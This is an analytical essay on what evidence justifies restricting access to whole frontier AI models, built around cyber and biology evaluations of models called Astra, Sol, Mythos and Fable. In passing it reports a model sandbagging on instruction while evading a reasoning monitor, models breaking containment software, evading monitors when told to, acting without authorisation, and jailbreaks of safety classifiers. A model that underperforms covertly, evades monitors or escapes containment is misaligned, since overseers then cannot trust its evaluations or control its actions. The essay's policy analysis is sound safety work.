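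Unauthorised actions by the model are a more serious omission. They can happen in any of the 9.5 million harmless sessions, and a classifier for malicious requests may not stop them. If one in a million of these sessions led to $1 million of such damage, the expected cost would be $9.5 million, which would cancel the entire benefit of the release even if nobody misused the model.

The calculation is least reliable for the largest harms. A one-in-a-million chance of $19 trillion in damage has the same average as a certain loss of $19 million, but a society can absorb a $19 million loss and might not recover from a $19 trillion one. The people who would suffer from an engineered epidemic are also mostly not the people who benefit from better programming help. The average is of little help in judging this kind of harm, because the judgment depends on how likely the worst outcome is and whether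 anyone could contain it.

### Time lost by defenders, and harm let through

A wide restriction harms defenders mostly by delaying them. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla found 22 security-sensitive bugs in one version of Firefox with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 two versions later with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. But an older model is clearly a poor substitute for a newer one in some of this work. TechSpot writes that organisations with access to Mythos Preview had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June.

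More recent figures suggest the gap persists. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. A defender without access to Mythos 5.2 would leave those bugs unfixed. Anthropic reduces this risk by letting its enterprise customers use the model through its code-scanning product even if they haven't joined the verification programme.

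The harm from lost time depends on what attackers have. While they have nothing comparable, a flaw that a defender repairs a month late may do no damage. Once a rival publishes a model of similar strength, defenders who are still waiting for access are exposed. Peter Swire, the cybersecurity professor who criticised the June order, adds that the United States harms its own security if its allies can't protect their infrastructure. He compares the order to the American export limits on encryption in the early 1990s, which separated what people could use at home from what they could share abroad. The government relaxed many of those limits later in the decade. Stokel-Walker suggests that companies cut off from American models may turn to Chinese ones, or to workarounds that are harder to monitor.

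In biology, a wide restriction delays research. Anthropic says its protein specialists sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Fable 5 still blocked molecular design, among other subjects, after the August revision, so a laboratory without trusted access could lose months on a project that might have led to a treatment.

The damage from a restriction that is too narrow is harder to document, because successful misuse may never be discovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts thought from the start that Fable 5's guardrails might be too weak. Others were complaining that the same guardrails blocked too much. Both groups can be right, because a classifier can block a hospital's security team and still miss a persistent attacker.

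Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. Anthropic also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A block that is too wide delays legitimate research until Anthropic corrects it, as the company partly did in August. If a block is too narrow and one of these programmes gets the help it needs, Anthropic can't undo that by correcting the classifier afterwards.

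## What evidence justifies restricting a whole model

To weigh a wide restriction against a narrow one, a developer has to estimate how dangerous the model is, and a threshold result supplies only part of that estimate. If a model crosses its developer's threshold for hacking, that justifies some restriction on hacking, but not yet a wide restriction that would also stop people from using the model to translate letters or check tax returns.

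Anyone who proposes a broad tier is relying on some of the following claims, and each can fail separately:

1. The evaluation measured the model's full ability and didn't exaggerate it.
2. The result means real uplift for attackers.
3. The same ability isn't already available elsewhere.
4. Narrower safeguards fail, or the developer can't build them in time.
5. The danger spans several domains, or needs no malicious user.

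To justify restricting a whole model because of misuse, a developer has to show that the dangerous ability is real, useful to attackers and hard to get elsewhere, and that narrower safeguards won't contain it. A model that acts without authorisation can do damage without giving anyone uplift, and it is no safer because a rival has an equally capable model. To justify a restriction on those grounds, the developer needs evidence that the model oversteps its instructions and that limiting its tools wouldn't be enough.

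### What would support or defeat each claim

A test can understate a model's ability because the model refused some questions, had too little time or lacked good tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. How refusals are counted can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. On a test of practical biology laboratory know-how in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The best evidence of a model's full ability comes from testing a version that doesn't refuse, with good tools, long runs and questions the model can't have seen.

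A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on a test of dangerous knowledge. The monitor caught nearly all of the cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra did this only on instruction, so the experiment isn't evidence that its real scores are too low, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of safety. A high score is harder to fake, and is misleading mainly when the model saw the answers in training, which is called contamination.

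A large trial comparing people with and without the model can show uplift, meaning that the model makes people more able to cause harm. The claim of uplift would fail if such a trial found no difference, or if there were proof that attackers get stuck on something the model can't supply, such as a controlled material. In hacking, a model's ability leads more directly to harm, because a model that writes and runs a working exploit has already done much of the attacker's work.

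To show that an ability is scarce, a developer can give the same tasks to other models and tools available to attackers. If any of them does as well as the developer's model, the claim fails. A model that another company offers only to approved users doesn't count as available.

The claim that narrower safeguards fail requires a demonstrated jailbreak that outsiders can reproduce, that works on many harmful requests, and that leaves the model's skill intact. Evidence that the capability is hard to separate from the rest of the model would strengthen the claim. The claim would be much weaker if skilled outside testers tried for weeks and found no jailbreak. It is easier to show that a developer has not had time to build narrower safeguards, but this justifies restricting the whole model only for as long as building them takes, such as six weeks for a classifier.

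Danger in several domains isn't enough by itself, because a developer can block hacking and virology separately, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The case for a broad tier is much stronger when there is no subject to block, for example when a model exceeds its authority during ordinary office work. It fails if the behaviour appears only in one kind of task, or if taking away the model's internet access and credentials prevents it. (Jakub Pachocki's perplexity proposal depends on a more general version of this claim, that new dangers will arrive with general ability.)

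### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and it published no scores. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. The evidence it released then, and in the system card two days later, is among the most detailed any developer has published for a threshold decision.

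OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix, and must build an attack in stages until it can run its own code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead, so the perfect score reflects recall as well as skill.

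To check for memorization, OpenAI built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still managed to run its own code much more often than Sol, while writing far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Those discoveries are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have memorized unpublished flaws. Astra also did better on a benchmark built from privately written programs, solving 99.2% of the reverse-engineering tasks with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

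Then OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, but no ideas, and supervised it only for safety. It could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had used lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found a way within 12 hours for an ordinary user to take full control. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that this attack combined several flaws, but wrote two days later that it used one.

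*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular ran its own browser test with the sandbox switched off.

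The definition of Critical that OpenAI relied on requires working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company has described two successes of its own. Irregular may have set a stricter standard for "hardened", or given the model less time. The rating seems defensible, but it depends on how OpenAI itself interpreted "many" and "hardened".

Even on a generous reading, the evidence does not support most of the case for a broad tier. The ability is real, and an attacker who typed in a goal could have got much the same result as OpenAI's experts. It is less certain that the ability is scarce, because both testers compared Astra mainly with OpenAI's own earlier model and not with Anthropic's Mythos line. The evidence is weakest that narrower safeguards fail. When OpenAI asked for demonstration exploits, the public version of Astra completed 2.4% of the requests, and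 the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Four private testing companies, with more insight into the safeguards than a customer would have, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and it says it fixed them.

In August, OpenAI didn't know how well these safeguards would hold, so temporarily restricting the whole model was reasonable. By September, the published evidence no longer supported withholding Astra from the public, though nearly all of it came from OpenAI or its contractors. If an independent team reproduced a universal cyber jailbreak, the evidence would again support withholding the model.

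Wide restrictions inside the company have better support. OpenAI built a test from 22 pieces of software modelled on the kind it uses to contain and connect its models. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. A model that can do this needs monitoring whatever its task. The tendency to misbehave seems to have fallen between Sol and Astra, which drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, which makes the lower count less reassuring.

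### GPT-5.6 Sol and a restriction without a finding

Two months before Astra's rating, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, on much less evidence. OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity and said it didn't cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI reports that in tests involving Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but never produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had built the misuse safeguards that a High rating requires.

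OpenAI also defended the phased release by saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this model was a large step up in general ability. The point about benchmarks applies to every released model, so it can't explain why this one needed an access list.

A better argument for caution is that Sol nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld, on ExploitBench. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Sol scored 73.5% in OpenAI's own tests, and Mythos Preview scored 74.2%. Attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview, so its existence doesn't show that Sol's ability was already available to them. The scores are a good reason to test Sol's safeguards hard before a public launch.

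They don't show that the safeguards would fail, and nobody reported that the safeguards had failed. Neither OpenAI nor the government identified a danger that spanned multiple subjects. The restriction makes sense as a short period for official testing, and OpenAI expected it to last only weeks. Almost no published evidence supported a judgement that Sol was too dangerous for the public.

### When a rival has already released the ability

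A company can also loosen a restriction because a competitor has weaker safeguards, if its framework has a marginal-risk clause like OpenAI's. The reasoning is that if attackers can get what they want from the competitor, the restriction only inconveniences honest users.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, grants that the clause has some good effects, because a developer that uses it must say publicly that it is lowering its standard. He also thinks it is easy to abuse, especially when the competitor's model is actually weaker, and that two companies could each point to the other as the reckless one. He would make the developer name the competitor and explain what it did. He would also require that the developer's model be no more capable than the competitor's and that its protections include everything the competitor has and more, with a trusted third party to judge both.

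These changes would help, but a problem remains when several models could each enable the same attack. Suppose five companies each sell such a model, and the attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that closing its own model would not prevent the attack, although together the five make it possible. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it. If one company blocks 60% of harmful requests, a second that made this promise could drop from 99% to 61% and still keep it. The clause's condition about overall risk should prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

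The evidence for restricting a whole model should include comparisons with two baselines. Comparing the model with what attackers can get today shows whether one more restriction would prevent anything. Comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 that OpenAI uses to define its biology threshold, shows how much the industry as a whole has added to attackers' capabilities. A company that loosens its safeguards should have to report both comparisons.

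Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. It wrote in its revised policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. That may be true of a long pause by a leading company, but it is a weak argument against a delay of a few weeks, like the one OpenAI accepted for Astra.

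### Biology and the first precautionary tier

In May 2025, Anthropic set the precedent for applying stricter safeguards before confirming that a model needs them. It released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, though *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company hadn't determined whether the model crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule the danger out, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested.

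The protections Anthropic then applied were modest. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. The broader measures were more than 100 security controls for the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. An ordinary customer would hardly have noticed these changes. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date for finishing that study.

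The most direct evidence on whether mid-2025 AI models helped novices with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial with 153 participants. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without them. The difference was not statistically significant.

This is a useful check on the benchmarks, but it is a weak basis for saying that the models gave no help. If the groups were nearly equal in size, about four people succeeded with a model and five without. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

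0.052 − 0.066 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ −0.014 ± 0.075

The models could have lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points or nearly doubled it, raising it by about 6 points. These estimates are rough because the formula is crude when so few people succeed. A trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling. The participants were also novices, so the result doesn't show how much a model would help a trained virologist or a state programme.

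Models have changed a lot since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mostly from testing the models themselves. Astra scored 56% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22%. On a similar test, it got the highest score yet recorded by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. But Astra did about as well as Sol on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, and worse than Sol on a third test. OpenAI calls its High rating for Astra in biology precautionary and says laboratory studies might change it.

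Astra stayed below OpenAI's provisional markers for Critical on four tests of biological design. OpenAI set those markers partly by surveying 14 outside experts and admits that choosing them was difficult. Sol had scored 7.6% on one older design test that OpenAI was retiring, but Astra scored 0%, which may be better evidence about the test than about the model.

SecureBio also measured the safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. For Sol the figures were 66.2% and 99%. The roughly one in six requests that Astra failed to refuse would support a wider restriction if its answers included serious help with a weapon. SecureBio had noted that the answers Sol's safeguards let through vary a lot in risk, so some of Astra's may have been nearly harmless.

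The evidence in biology therefore supports strong security and a block on the dangerous subjects, with a generous margin because the worst outcome is so severe. It doesn't yet support withholding whole models from the public. A properly sized trial showing large uplift, together with a jailbreak that reliably bypassed the block, would justify that restriction.

### Who has to prove what

The main argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that proof may come too late. Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A developer that waits for proof would be selling the model in the meantime, and it can't fully undo a release. For this reason, Anthropic's policy in 2025 required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

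Ambiguity has since become normal. AiNews reports that Anthropic had hoped the policy's thresholds would give the whole industry a clear signal to act, but acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity" around them when it revised the policy in 2026.

The objection is that "cannot rule out" can justify anything, because no amount of testing excludes an ability completely. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. If it had the same independent chance of solving each one, a true success rate of 35% would still produce seven failures about one time in twenty:

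(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 1%. An official who wants to restrict a whole model, or a company that wants its product to look powerful, can therefore always say correctly that nobody has ruled out the danger.

A developer can answer much of this objection by fitting the restriction to the evidence. Weak evidence was enough to justify Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 because their downsides were so small. Closing a model has far larger downsides, so under the break-even calculation it takes a larger expected harm to justify. The developer should also state in advance how likely the ability has to be before it acts, so that "cannot rule out" is tied to a specific probability.

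A precautionary tier can also have an expiry date and stated conditions for narrowing it. The actual cases had only some of these features. Anthropic gave a condition for removing its protections but no date. The US executive order of June 2026 limits voluntary vetting before release to 30 days, according to Associated Press (2026), but the government hadn't yet worked out the process when it asked OpenAI to restrict Sol. OpenAI tied its August pause to new security requirements, but it gave no date and too little detail for an outsider to check the requirements.

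The most important rule is what happens on the tier's last day. If the tier continues until somebody proves the model safe, the end date has no effect. If it lapses, a developer under commercial pressure only has to wait. It would be better for the tier to narrow automatically unless its supporters bring new evidence, with an exception for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help make a biological weapon. The conditions must also describe a result that someone could obtain, such as "two outside teams each spend 200 expert hours and find no universal jailbreak", rather than "the model is safe".

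### A test for a proposed broad tier

A reviewer could put these questions to whoever proposes the tier, whether that is a developer or a government.

| Question | If the answer is no, or nobody knows |
|---|---|
| Does the proposal name a specific harm, who or what would cause it, and the steps in between? | Return the proposal. |
| Has someone outside the developer confirmed the ability on fresh tasks, with refusals switched off? | Treat the finding as provisional and order the test. |
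| Would attackers do measurably better with the model than without it? | If a good trial says no, drop misuse as a reason. If nobody knows, consider how severe and reversible the harm is. |
| Do those attackers lack an equally good tool today? | Expect the restriction to prevent little, and check the fixed baseline before loosening anything. |
| Have skilled outsiders defeated the narrowest safeguard that covers the danger? | Use the narrow safeguard. If nobody has tested it, restrict the model only for as long as testing takes. |
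| Does the model overstep its instructions on ordinary tasks, even with limited tools and access? | Drop unauthorised action as a reason for withholding the model. Keep monitoring it. |
| Does each part of the tier answer a danger in the proposal, such as security for theft or monitoring for unauthorised actions? | Remove the parts that don't. |
| Does the tier have an end date, a testable condition for narrowing, and a judge who doesn't work for the proposer? | Add them before the tier takes effect. |

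For misuse, a lasting broad tier requires a yes to every question except the one about overstepping. For unauthorised action, it requires a yes to every question except those about attackers and their tools, and the narrow safeguard is a limit on the model's access. If an essential answer is unknown and the harm would be severe and irreversible, the reviewer can approve a provisional tier for 30 days and renew it only if the missing test is under way.
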